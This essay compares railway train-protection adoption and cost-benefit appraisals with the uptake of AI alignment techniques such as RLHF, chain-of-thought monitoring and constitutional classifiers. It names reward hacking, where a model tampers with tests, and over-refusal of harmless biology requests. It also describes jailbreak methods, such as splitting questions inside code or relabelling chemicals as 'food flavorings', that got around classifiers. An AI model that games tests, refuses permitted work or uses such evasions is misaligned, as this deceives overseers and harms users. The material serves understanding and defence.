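# Why known safety techniques go unadopted: automatic train protection and the uptake of alignment methods

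## Train protection, alignment techniques and what it means to adopt them

Automatic train protection (ATP) is equipment that continuously monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. Passing a red signal, which the industry calls a signal passed at danger, is very rare for any one driver but happens fairly often on a large railway, and it occasionally leads to a collision with another train. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, counted 224 fatal collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010. Missed red signals caused 61 of them, more than any other known cause, and excessive speed caused another 23.

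Electronics good enough to prevent both kinds of accident existed by the late 1980s, and cruder devices are much older, but many trains ran without either. By 1947, American railroads had equipment on more than 14,100 miles of track that could brake a train when its driver failed to respond to a signal. In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25 people. The line had no such braking equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a briefing for the US Congress.

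Artificial intelligence may have a similar gap between known safety methods and their use. Researchers have developed several methods for making AI models behave as intended or for detecting when they don't, but these methods protect people only once the companies that build the models use them. Railways have a century of records on what delays or speeds up the adoption of safety techniques.

### How automatic train protection works

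On a conventional line, the driver reads instructions from signals along the track. The signals divide the track into sections, and because trains take so long to stop, each signal also indicates what the next one shows. Automatic train protection (ATP) also sends this information directly from the track to a computer on the train.

An electronic unit beside the line reads the state of the signals and turns it into a message for a balise, a small transponder fixed between the rails. The balise has no power supply of its own. The European Commission's *Subsystems and Constituents of the ERTMS* (ERTMS is the European programme for common rail signalling) explains that the antenna under a passing train energises the balise and picks up the message. The message contains speed limits, gradients and the movement authority, which is how far ahead the train may go.

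The computer then works backwards from the place where the train must stop. Wheel sensors, accelerometers and radar give it the train's speed and position. Its knowledge of how well the train brakes comes from data that staff have entered. In the simplest case, with level track and steady braking, the highest safe speed at a distance d from the stopping point is

v = √(2bd)

where b is the rate at which the brakes slow the train. Take a train that can lose 0.7 metres per second of speed every second. With 1,430 metres to go it may do 100 mph, and with 500 metres to go about 59 mph. Plotted against distance, these limits form a braking curve, and the computer compares the train's actual speed with the curve all the way down. UNIFE's *ERTMS Levels* (2010), a rail industry factsheet, names the two results of the calculation as the maximum speed and the next braking point. Real systems also have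 to allow for gradient, worn brakes and slippery rails, and a large freight train may need several miles.

Transport for NSW's leaflet *How does Automatic Train Protection work?* describes the equipment for Sydney's trains. If the train goes over its limit, the driver sees and hears an alarm. If the driver does nothing, the system applies the brake to slow the train, or an emergency brake to stop it. The driver still drives, and the system does nothing while the train stays within its limit.

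The computer supervises the train continuously, even though it receives information only at intervals, when the train passes a balise. It keeps enforcing the last message until the next one arrives. Early versions of ATP supervised the train only intermittently. According to the IRSE, the signalling engineers' professional body, a driver who had acknowledged a warning could usually release the brakes and even speed up again.

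ATP therefore catches missed red signals and excess speed anywhere on equipped track, provided its data are right. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history from the British rail regulator, explains that if staff enter too low a figure for a train's braking capability, the train brakes early and the line carries fewer trains, while too high a figure means the computer can no longer supervise the train safely. Protection against signallers' mistakes comes mostly from interlocking, much older machinery that makes it impossible to set two conflicting routes at once.

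### AWS, TPWS, PTC and ETCS

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) is the older British device. As a train approaches a restrictive signal, a magnet in the track triggers a horn in the cab, and the brakes come on if the driver does not press a button to acknowledge it. This protects against a driver who has fallen ill or stopped paying attention, but not against one who presses the button out of habit and carries on. The Independent called AWS "advisory" and ATP "supervisory", since the driver cannot cancel ATP.

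The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) came later. It brakes trains at selected signals and speed restrictions but does not monitor their speed in between. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Rail Safety* (2007) describes how it works. Two loops lie on the track some way before the signal. The first starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, the emergency brake comes on. The distance between the loops sets the speed that triggers the brake. The timer on passenger trains runs for just under a second, so loops 20 metres apart trigger the brake on a train travelling faster than about 46 mph. Another pair of loops at the signal stops a train that passes it at red, whatever its speed.

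TPWS is designed to stop a train within the overlap, a margin of about 180 metres beyond the signal, but it cannot guarantee this above roughly 70 mph. An extended version, TPWS+, works up to 100 mph at key locations. All passenger trains have the same timer setting, although some brake much better than others.

In a near miss at Didcot in August 2007, both British systems operated within seconds of each other. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's (2008) reconstruction, the driver acknowledged the AWS horn for a yellow signal and carried on at about 67 mph. Ten seconds before the train reached the red signal, the TPWS loops triggered the emergency brake. Five seconds after that, the AWS horn sounded for the red signal, and the driver cancelled it within a second. The train passed the signal at 53.5 mph and stopped 22 seconds later, beyond the junction. It had reached the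 point of possible collision 13 seconds after the rear of another train cleared it.

Positive train control (PTC) is the American form of ATP. Federal law defines it as a system that must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. The last two go beyond a driver's failure to obey a signal. The law prescribes no particular technology, and most railroads added transponders, sensors and radio links to their existing signals. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), which oversees the mandate, also requires the systems to be interoperable, so that one company's locomotive responds to the equipment on another company's line. PTC does not address accidents involving trespassers or cars on level crossings, which accounted for about 95% of American rail deaths in the ten years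 to February 2016.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is full ATP built to a common standard, and catches the same driver errors. At level 1, balises pass the movement authority to the train at fixed points. At level 2, a radio centre receives each train's position and sends the authority by radio, so the train can receive a new authority between balises when the line ahead clears. An add-on module can link ETCS equipment to the older national systems.

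European countries took up ATP at very different rates. According to Evans, the share of track that had it in 2009 was 99.0% in the Netherlands, 90.0% in Germany, 47.2% in France and 4.2% in the United Kingdom. These figures somewhat understate the share of traffic protected, because railways tend to equip busy lines first. In France, 79.1% of train-kilometres ran under ATP in 2007.

| Year | Country | Event | Source |
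|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | US | Congress orders a study of devices for automatic train control | Congressional Research Service |
| 1922 | US | Regulator orders automatic stop or control devices on 49 railroads | Congressional Research Service |
| 1947 | US | Regulator requires automatic stop, control or in-cab signals for trains at 80 mph or more | Congressional Research Service |
| 1970 | US | National Transportation Safety Board makes its first recommendation on automatic train control | Congressional Research Service |
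| Late 1980s | Britain | British Rail, the national operator, plans ATP for the whole network | Evans |
| 1994 | Britain | British Rail and Railtrack, the track owner, conceive TPWS | Rail Accident Investigation Branch |
| 1995 | Britain | Transport minister decides against network-wide ATP | Evans |
| 1997 | Britain | Trial installations of TPWS succeed | Rail Accident Investigation Branch |
| 2000 | Britain | Regulations requiring TPWS come into force, and wide fitting begins | Rail Accident Investigation Branch |
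| 2002–03 | Britain | Railways install TPWS across the network | Evans |
| 2008 | US | Congress requires PTC by the end of 2015 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2015 | US | Congress moves the deadline to 2018, with up to two further years for some railroads | Congressional Research Service |
| 2020 | US | PTC operates on all 57,536 required route miles | Federal Railroad Administration |

### Frontier labs and alignment techniques

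A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their main products are language models. These are very large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets those numbers in two main phases. In pretraining, the lab feeds the model an enormous body of text and has it predict each next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct ones more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer.

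The next stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a scoring process gives each attempt a number called the reward. For a program repair, the reward might depend only on whether the code passes its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more frequent. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. A model that passes the tests by tampering with them earns the same reward as one that fixes the fault, so training reinforces the tampering too. An engineer also cannot inspect the trained model to see what it has learned, as one might inspect a relay.

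An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI model act as its developers and users intend, or to show whether it does. One is learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, the lab trains a second model to predict their choices, and that model's scores become the reward for training the first. Another is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A separate program reads this text and flags problems such as a plan to tamper with tests, so that the lab can block the action or investigate. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what actually produces the model's behaviour.

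In railway terms, human feedback is closer to driver training, while monitoring is closer to ATP because it is designed to detect the failures that will occasionally happen.

### Five stages of uptake

"Adoption" is an ambiguous term. A railway that has fitted a protection system to half its trains but leaves it switched off could fairly be described as having adopted the system or not. "Uptake" here means the whole process of taking a technique from invention to reliable routine use. This process has five stages, and a technique can get stuck at any of them.

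1. *Invented.* Somebody has shown that the technique works at least once and has described it well enough for others to build it. It stalls here if nobody who runs trains, or trains frontier models, has a reason to try it. An academic group may demonstrate a method on a small model and have no means of testing it on a large one whose weights a company keeps private.

2. *Tried.* An operator runs the technique on part of its own system to find out what it does and what it costs. Trials can succeed and lead nowhere. British Rail's two ATP pilots worked technically, and the minister still turned down the national scheme as poor value for money. American railroads began developing radio-based train control in 1983, got it to work, and judged it uneconomic to deploy nationwide.

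3. *Installed.* The equipment is on the trains and the track, or the method is part of how a lab trains or runs the models that people actually use. ATP needs both halves, and different companies often own them, so each has reason to wait for the other. A lab owns both halves, but it can still stop partway, for instance by monitoring the model it sells and leaving its own staff's use of the same model unwatched.

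4. *Working reliably.* The technique is switched on with the right settings, and people heed it. In mid-2018, 73% of American passenger locomotives had operable PTC equipment, while PTC was running on 2% of the passenger network. People can undo a working system too. Network Rail, which took over the British tracks from Railtrack, worried that needless TPWS braking would teach drivers to reset the equipment and drive on, according to the Office of Rail Regulation. An AI monitor that raises too many false alarms invites the same response.

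5. *Required by rule.* A law or regulator obliges operators to have the technique, and somebody checks. Uptake can stall even here, because the rule may settle for less than the best available equipment. The British regulations required TPWS as a stopgap to last no later than 2009, and it is still in service.

The order of the stages can vary. Congress required PTC years before most railroads had a system ready to install, so the rule came near the beginning and forced the other stages to follow. Learning from human feedback, by contrast, became routine at the frontier labs without any law requiring it. A technique's stage is also much easier to establish on a railway than at an AI lab. Balises are bolted between the rails, where a regulator can count them, but outsiders mostly learn what a lab does to its models from what the lab chooses to publish.

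Train protection took decades to pass through these stages in Britain and the United States, with long periods of little progress and a few rapid advances. Which forces moved it from one stage to the next, and do the same forces act on AI labs?

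## The cost-benefit case against automatic train protection

In 1995 the government refused network-wide ATP, a decision that would have been hard to predict a few years earlier. British Rail had already chosen to fit ATP, a public inquiry had told it to do so faster, and ministers had promised to pay.

### From promise to refusal

In August 1986 the Chief Inspecting Officer of Railways, Major C.F. Rose, wrote that Britain would need some form of ATP to avoid more accidents like a recent collision at Wembley. British Rail's managers thought at the time that the safety benefits could not justify the investment. They changed their minds in November 1988 and agreed to introduce ATP over ten years at a cost of £140m. The following month, a collision at Clapham Junction in south London killed 35 people.

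Anthony Hidden, a senior barrister, led the public inquiry into the Clapham rail crash. JESIP, a British emergency services programme, reproduces his 1989 report in *Clapham Rail Crash* (2022). Hidden traced the crash to faulty wiring in the signalling. Automatic train protection (ATP) could not have prevented it, because the equipment would have received the same false information as the driver. He recommended ATP anyway, and wanted British Rail to finish installing it within five years of choosing a system, with high priority for the busiest lines.

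British Rail planned to install ATP on only part of its network, and Hidden agreed. French experience suggested that ATP on 30% of route miles could cover 80% of traffic. British Rail expected a selective system to cost about £140m, against £380m for a comprehensive one that sent information to trains continuously.

Hidden worried more about delay. Within days of a 1952 collision at Harrow that killed 112 people, British Rail had announced that it would introduce AWS widely, and it still had not finished. He thought ATP might lose its urgency in the same way if no serious accident happened before 1991, when British Rail was due to choose a system.

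Hidden also criticised British Rail's arithmetic. Its managers had reviewed accidents between 1970 and 1986 and estimated that ATP would have saved £6m to £10m a year, valuing each death at £500,000, the official figure for road accidents. They compared these yearly savings with the cost of the ten-year installation programme, without adding them up over the life of the equipment. Hidden asked British Rail and the Department of Transport to review how they appraised safety spending. ATP was rejected on the basis of the fuller appraisal that British Rail later carried out.

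Cecil Parkinson, the transport secretary, accepted the report in November 1989 and assured the House of Commons that finance would not stand in the way (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 November 1989 vol 159 cc835-49*). British Rail piloted ATP on the Great Western main line and the Chiltern line. In 1993 the government decided to privatise the railway. Riddington, Beck and Cowie attribute the postponement of ATP to this decision in *Evaluating train protection systems* (2004). British Rail's board told the Chief Inspecting Officer that tight finances and uncertainty about the future had affected the ATP timetable.

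British Rail reported on the pilots in 1994 and put the net cash cost of network-wide ATP at about £759m over 20 years, a figure a minister later repeated in Hansard's *HC Deb 05 November 1996 vol 284 c413W* (1996). Brian Mawhinney, by then transport secretary, announced the refusal on 30 March 1995 in a written answer, Hansard's *HC Deb 30 March 1995 vol 257 cc781-3W* (1995). The accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides. British Rail and Railtrack had advised him that the costs of network-wide ATP far outweighed the benefits. The Health and Safety Commission, the national safety authority, agreed and thought other safety spending would save more lives.

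Mawhinney still allowed ATP in some places. The pilot lines kept it, he accepted advice to make it standard on new high-speed lines, and the safety authorities were to look with Railtrack for places where ATP or something cheaper might be worth the money. The network-wide scheme he refused was larger than the one British Rail had first proposed. Michael Meacher, for the opposition, argued in the Commons in July 1995 that ATP on the busiest 30% of the network could have saved dozens of lives in five years and would have cost less than half of what the government had spent on promoting privatisation (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 July 1995 vol 263 cc10-1*, 1995). The minister who replied called these figures wrong but offered no others.

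### How the sum works

Evans reviewed the decision soon afterwards in *The economics of automatic train protection in Britain* (1996). He accepted that ATP would certainly save lives but found that its costs far outweighed its benefits.

The calculation starts with the accidents that the equipment should prevent. In a simple version, the yearly benefit is

B = f × (nV + D)

where f is the number of preventable accidents expected in a year, n is the average number of deaths in each, V is the value of preventing a fatality, and D is the average cost of damage and disruption. Injuries count as fractions of a death. British Rail counted a major injury as a tenth. V is not the price of any particular person's life. Officials base it on what people are willing to pay for small reductions in risk.

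Appraisers then discount the future, which means that they count a saving in ten years' time as worth less than the same saving today. At a discount rate r, a benefit of B every year for T years has a present value of

B × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of the benefits divided by that of the costs. A benefit of £1 a year for 20 years has a present value of £9.82 at a discount rate of 8%, and £14.88 at 3%.

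In his later review, Evans presented the figures for British ATP alongside his own estimate for TPWS and the American regulator's estimate for PTC. All three cover 20 years.

| | British ATP | TPWS | American PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 8% | None | 3% |
| Value of preventing a fatality | £784,000 | £1.25m | $6m |
| Cost | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
| Benefit: deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m | $473m |
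| Benefit: damage and disruption prevented | £32m | £40m | $201m |
| Total safety benefit | £57m | £99m | $674m |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Outcome | Refused in 1995 | Installed in 2002–03 | Required in 2008, in full service in 2020 |

The £57m benefit from British ATP equals about £5.8m a year, close to the bottom of the range British Rail's managers estimated in 1988. The cost estimate changed much more, partly because the later one covered the whole network and partly because the early one was too low. Evans suspects that even £482m was an underestimate.

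He also notes that 8% is a higher discount rate than appraisers would now use. But even with no discounting, the benefit-cost ratio would be only 0.15. Twenty years of benefit would come to about £116m, and the cost would rise to the £759m in British Rail's cash estimate.

ATP would have broken even only if V, the value of preventing a fatality, had been about £14m instead of £784,000. Subtracting the £32m of avoided damage from the cost leaves £450m. At £784,000 each, the £25m of prevented casualties represents about 32 deaths after discounting, so ATP would have cost about £14m for each death prevented. David Maidment, a manager who helped British Rail to rank its safety schemes, remembers the same figure (Maidment, in *'The Toss of a Coin', Chapter 13 / 1*), although the £1bn cost and four lives a year that he gives with it work out at nearer £8m.

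The benefit doubles if preventable accidents are twice as common, so it matters a lot which lines get the equipment. If 30% of the route miles brought 80% of the benefit, and the cost fell in proportion to the mileage, the ratio would rise from 0.12 to about 0.3. That is optimistic, because a train that uses a busy line for only part of its journey still needs a full set of equipment.

None of these changes alone brings the ratio near 1, but it reaches about 0.8 with no discounting, ATP on the busiest lines only, and the value of £2.5m per death that Riddington and colleagues prefer. The case against equipping the whole network was therefore strong, but the case against equipping only the busiest lines depended on assumptions that reasonable people could dispute.

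The ratios are also a poor guide to what governments did. Britain refused ATP at 0.12 and then built TPWS at 0.18, though part of that gap is only because Evans did not discount the TPWS figures. The United States built PTC at 0.05, or about $165m for each death prevented. Evans quotes the Federal Railroad Administration's view that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC".

Evans explains such decisions by an argument long popular in railways and aviation, that operators should adopt any measure that would eliminate a known risk, regardless of the size of the risk or the cost of the measure. Evans thinks this is a mistake, but he understands its appeal to officials, who may be blamed if they reject a measure and people then die in an accident it would have prevented.

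### "Reasonably practicable" and "gross disproportion"

The calculation also mattered under British law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers, including railway companies, to protect their staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". If a measure fails this test, the general duty does not require it. In 1995 the Health and Safety Executive advised that network-wide ATP was not reasonably practicable by its usual criteria. Riddington and colleagues recount that Railtrack's director of safety told the Chief Inspecting Officer that year that the company had no legal basis for providing ATP if it was not reasonably practicable.

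The phrase is older than the Act, and its main interpretation comes from a 1949 case about a coal miner's death. Lord Asquith, one of the judges, said that employers should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. They could leave out a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two and the risk was insignificant by comparison. This seems to mean that a measure can be compulsory even when it costs a good deal more than it is worth.

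Evans argues that the word "gross" made sense in 1949 but is no longer needed. The judges then had no official value for preventing a death, only compensation payments such as the £984 (about £27,000 in 2009 prices) that the miner's widow had received. An employer who weighed the cost of precautions against sums like that would have bought very few of them, so it was sensible to give safety extra weight. By 2009 the official value of preventing a fatality was £1.59m, about 60 times as much. Evans thinks this higher value already provides the extra weight that "gross disproportion" once did, so applying both counts the same concern twice.

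The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have chosen different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. That may be right as law, but it does not answer Evans's economic point. A better defence of the phrase would be that appraisals leave things out, especially very large accidents, and that a margin in favour of safety compensates for the omissions. But nobody has settled how large the margin should be, and Evans believes this uncertainty pushes cautious managers and lawyers towards measures with benefit-cost ratios well below 1.

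The argument over the wording made no difference for ATP, which cost more than eight times its estimated benefit and so failed on both Evans's reading of the law and the traditional one. TPWS cost between five and six times its benefit and might have failed too, but Parliament avoided the question by passing regulations that specifically required TPWS.

### One line, simulated 1,000 times

Riddington and colleagues studied a single line, from London Paddington west to Didcot. Their work arose from the public inquiry into train protection that followed two serious crashes on the line, at Southall and Ladbroke Grove. They thought standard appraisals dealt badly with rare disasters, so they instead simulated 25 years of accidents on the line 1,000 times and counted how often ATP would have paid for itself.

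For each simulated year, the researchers drew a random number of accidents from a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently at a given average rate. Drivers on the line passed about 10.7 red signals a year in the central case, and 3.8% of such incidents led to an accident, which makes about 0.4 accidents a year. The researchers then drew the severity of each accident from a distribution based on 480 accidents. The harm was equivalent to less than a tenth of a death in 400 of them, and to between 25 and 50 deaths in the worst one.

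The program then valued the deaths and injuries at £2.5m per death, added the damage and disruption, discounted the total at 3% a year and subtracted the cost of ATP. It also allowed for growing traffic and safer carriages. The benefits exceeded the costs in 47.9% of the runs. The mean result was a gain of £10.8m, but the median was a loss of £0.6m.

The mean and the median can differ like this when much of the benefit comes from a few rare events. Suppose a device costs £10m and has a one in ten chance of preventing a £200m disaster. Its expected benefit is £20m, an average net gain of £10m. But in nine cases out of ten there is no disaster to prevent, and the owner loses £10m. The median result is therefore a loss, so anyone who judged the device by its usual result would think it a waste of money.

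Accidents on the Paddington line followed a similar but less extreme pattern. If each accident is assigned the midpoint of its severity band, the worst 13 of the 480 caused nearly 60% of the total harm. Before allowing for traffic growth, the line could expect about ten accidents in 25 years, with only about a 6% chance that any would kill ten or more people. Most of the simulated histories therefore contain no disaster, and the few that do pull the mean well above the median.

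Riddington and colleagues tried ten sets of assumptions. Under the least favourable, with a discount rate of 8% and each death valued at £1m, ATP paid for itself in 9.9% of runs and lost £6.4m on average. Under the most favourable, it paid for itself in 66.8% of runs and gained £42.3m on average. They found that the discount rate and the value of life influenced the results most. In their abstract, they report that the value of ATP is positive "over 50% of the time", which is true in the four most favourable cases but not quite in the central one.

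The simulation shows the spread of possible results well, but it does not raise ATP's estimated value, because a conventional calculation that used the same inputs and included the disasters would give roughly the same mean. ATP does better here than in Evans's table mainly because the line is busy, the discount rate is lower and the value placed on preventing a death is higher.

Riddington and colleagues also suggest that a neutral decision-maker would invest if the chance of a gain was above one half, so they call the central case marginal. This seems wrong, because someone who is neutral about risk should go by the mean gain, which is £10.8m here and a fairly clear argument for ATP on this line. The £10m device in the example above is a good purchase for a large organisation even though it pays off only one time in ten.

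Their criticism of British Rail is stronger. British Rail noted in its 1994 report that the deadliest ATP-preventable accident it had counted, at Paisley in 1979, killed seven people, and that it was easy to imagine one ten times worse. It recognised this as a crucial issue but saw no ready way to quantify it, so it left it out. In the distribution that Riddington and colleagues used, the three accidents equivalent to ten deaths or more account for about 29% of the harm. If British Rail's estimate missed a similar share, the benefit from preventing casualties should have been about £35m rather than £25m, which would raise the ratio for the whole network from 0.12 to 0.14.

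### What else the money could buy

Economists object to ATP because some other uses of the money would have saved more people.

After the Clapham crash and a fatal fire at King's Cross underground station, the government set aside £200m a year for up to three years for safety on British Rail. Staff and inquiries had proposed more than 300 schemes, which together would have cost over £300m a year. In 1990 Maidment and colleagues estimated how many deaths and injuries each scheme would prevent. The lowest cost per life saved was about £64,000. They decided that schemes below £1m per life saved would go ahead, those between £1m and £2m needed a closer look, and those above £2m needed an exceptional case. ATP, at £14m per life saved, was far above the £2m threshold.

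One of the cheaper efforts was to protect track workers. Trains killed up to 15 of them a year in the 1980s. British Rail briefed and trained its staff, tightened the rules and invested in warning equipment. Maidment recalls that the training alone stopped the deaths within a couple of years, and that none occurred for another two or three years, until privatisation brought in many new contractors. This is one manager's recollection, and the number of deaths might have fallen anyway. Still, track workers' deaths had been several times more numerous than the three or four deaths a year that ATP was expected to prevent, and the problem was much cheaper to deal with.

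Maidment also estimates that the money for ATP would have saved 400 lives if spent on road safety, perhaps 4,000 if spent on preventive health care, and at least 45,000 children's lives if spent on simple medicines in poor countries. These comparisons are a weaker argument against ATP than the one with track safety. British Rail had a safety budget, so a pound spent on ATP was a pound less for training. It had no means of funding a clinic abroad, and turning down ATP did not cause anyone else to fund one.

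Researchers also disagree about whether a death on the railway should count for more than one on the road. Riddington and colleagues think it should, because passengers cannot control the risk and people particularly want to avoid disasters. The survey evidence that Evans reviews is mostly against this. One early study, for London Underground, suggested valuing deaths there 50% more highly than deaths on the road, but later studies replaced that result. People gave rail and road deaths much the same value even after the Ladbroke Grove collision. None of the three major British studies found grounds for an extra premium on deaths in large accidents.

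Another argument against ATP turned out to be weak. If passengers paid for it through higher fares, some would switch to cars, which are more dangerous, and total deaths might rise. Evans and a colleague modelled this for a similar safety measure and found that the effect on overall safety would be small.

### When the largest losses are missing from the record

British Rail could have accounted for the disasters it left out by calculating how often one would have to happen for ATP to break even. At its own value of £784,000 per death, a crash that killed 70 people would count as a loss of about £55m. Network-wide ATP would have been worth its cost only if Britain expected an extra crash of that size roughly every 15 months. At £2.5m per death and with no discounting, one every six or seven years would have been enough.

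Past accidents can test both of these rates. If disasters happen at random, a period of N years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, any average rate above about 3/N a year. Twenty years without a crash on that scale are therefore enough to reject a rate of one every six or seven years. British Rail had not had such a crash through a driver's error since the 1950s. Omitting such a crash was a flaw in the appraisal, but correcting it would probably not have justified the network-wide scheme.

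The same test stops working when the possible loss is much larger. If the worst accident were 100 times as bad, with 7,000 deaths, ATP would break even at one such accident in about 125 years. It would take nearly 400 years without one to show that the rate was lower than that. No operator has records that long, and a new industry's would be far shorter. A larger loss can justify the expense even if it happens less often, but the rarer it is, the harder it is to estimate its frequency from experience.

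An appraisal of such a measure has to estimate the likelihood of the disaster from other evidence, such as near misses or an analysis of how the system could fail, and the result may vary by a factor of ten or more depending on whose estimate it uses. Leaving the disaster out because nobody can quantify it amounts to assuming that it will never happen. A manager who buys the measure should expect to see no benefit from it in most years, and probably over a whole career, even if buying it was the right decision.

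## What alignment techniques cost the labs that use them

British Rail could state both the costs and the benefits of automatic train protection in pounds. AI labs do not publish such appraisals for alignment techniques, and the benefits would be at least as hard to estimate as those of preventing a rail disaster that had not yet happened. People in the field use the term "alignment tax" for everything a developer gives up by applying an alignment technique, whether money, computing power, time, capability or users. This tax is easier to estimate than the benefits, because labs and outside researchers have measured several parts of it.

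### The parts of the tax

Labs most often measure how much computing power a technique uses. A technique that runs only during training uses it once per model, while one that checks every answer uses more as the lab gains customers. Some techniques, such as not applying rewards to the chain of thought, need no extra computing. A technique can also make the model slightly worse at ordinary work, make it refuse harmless requests, take up engineers' time, delay a release or drive users to a competitor.

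A lab can often accept one of these drawbacks to avoid another. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), refining the filter first would have delayed the general release by "weeks or months". The company chose to block some harmless requests instead. Its staff then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter, and in August they cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%.

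Some customers may have left in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one founder's impression, given without numbers, and his business benefits when customers spread their requests across models.

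The lab pays for the chips and engineers and loses sales, but refusals also make work harder for people outside the lab, such as a vaccine researcher who gets a weaker answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

The benefits of alignment techniques mostly go to people who may never use the product, such as the potential victims of a biological attack. Railways had a stronger incentive in this respect. Of the £57m that network-wide ATP would have saved in Britain, £32m was avoided damage and disruption, and much of that saving would have gone to the railway itself. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies three benefits that AI companies get from safety research, namely reputation, compliance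 with regulation, and a more useful product. Usefulness explains most of what happened to the oldest of these techniques.

### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, with demonstrations on Atari games and simulated robots. In January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for developers using its service.

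Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that pretraining GPT-3, then the company's largest model, had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) Reinforcement learning from human preferences took another 60, less than 2% as much. This training somewhat lowered the model's scores on academic tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary text prediction. OpenAI also paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers.

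In return, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company that sells answers would want that improvement even if it had no interest in safety. Delaney and colleagues describe training on human feedback as a safety technique that also made models more helpful. Work on human feedback accounted for 31 of the 80 safety papers they collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and all three companies train their models on some form of it.

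### Constitutional classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so it could help a novice through the many steps of making a chemical weapon. Constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen for jailbreaks. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

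*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built the first version. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Software then translates and paraphrases them, and disguises them with known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples to tell harmful text from harmless. One checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer as the main model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

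Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for success. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A more practical version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the computing needed for each answer by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

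Anthropic put the classifiers into production with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), about four months after they were published. It had not yet established whether the model was dangerous enough for its safety framework to require them. It described the extra computing they needed only as "moderate".

Attackers got around the first version by splitting a forbidden question into pieces scattered through a computer program, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that examines the answer together with the question. It halved the rate of serious breaches but cost 50% more to run than the first version.

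They brought the cost down by checking most traffic cheaply and only suspicious traffic thoroughly. If the cheap check costs c₁, the thorough one costs c₂, and a share q of traffic goes on to the thorough one, the average cost is

C = c₁ + q × c₂

In the first attempt, the cheap check was a model that cost about a third as much as the thorough one, and it sent about 10% of traffic on to the thorough check. The average cost was therefore about 43% of what it would have been to run the thorough check on all traffic, and most of it came from the cheap check.

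The final version replaces that model with a linear probe. A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text it handles. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because the language model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per fragment for a probe on a mid-sized model, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the average computation falls to about 0.055 × c₂, an eighth of what it was.

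| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In its summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at roughly 1%, which is consistent with 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from January 2025. The earlier system in the table refused only 0.073%, so the final version cut refusals by about a third relative to that system. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

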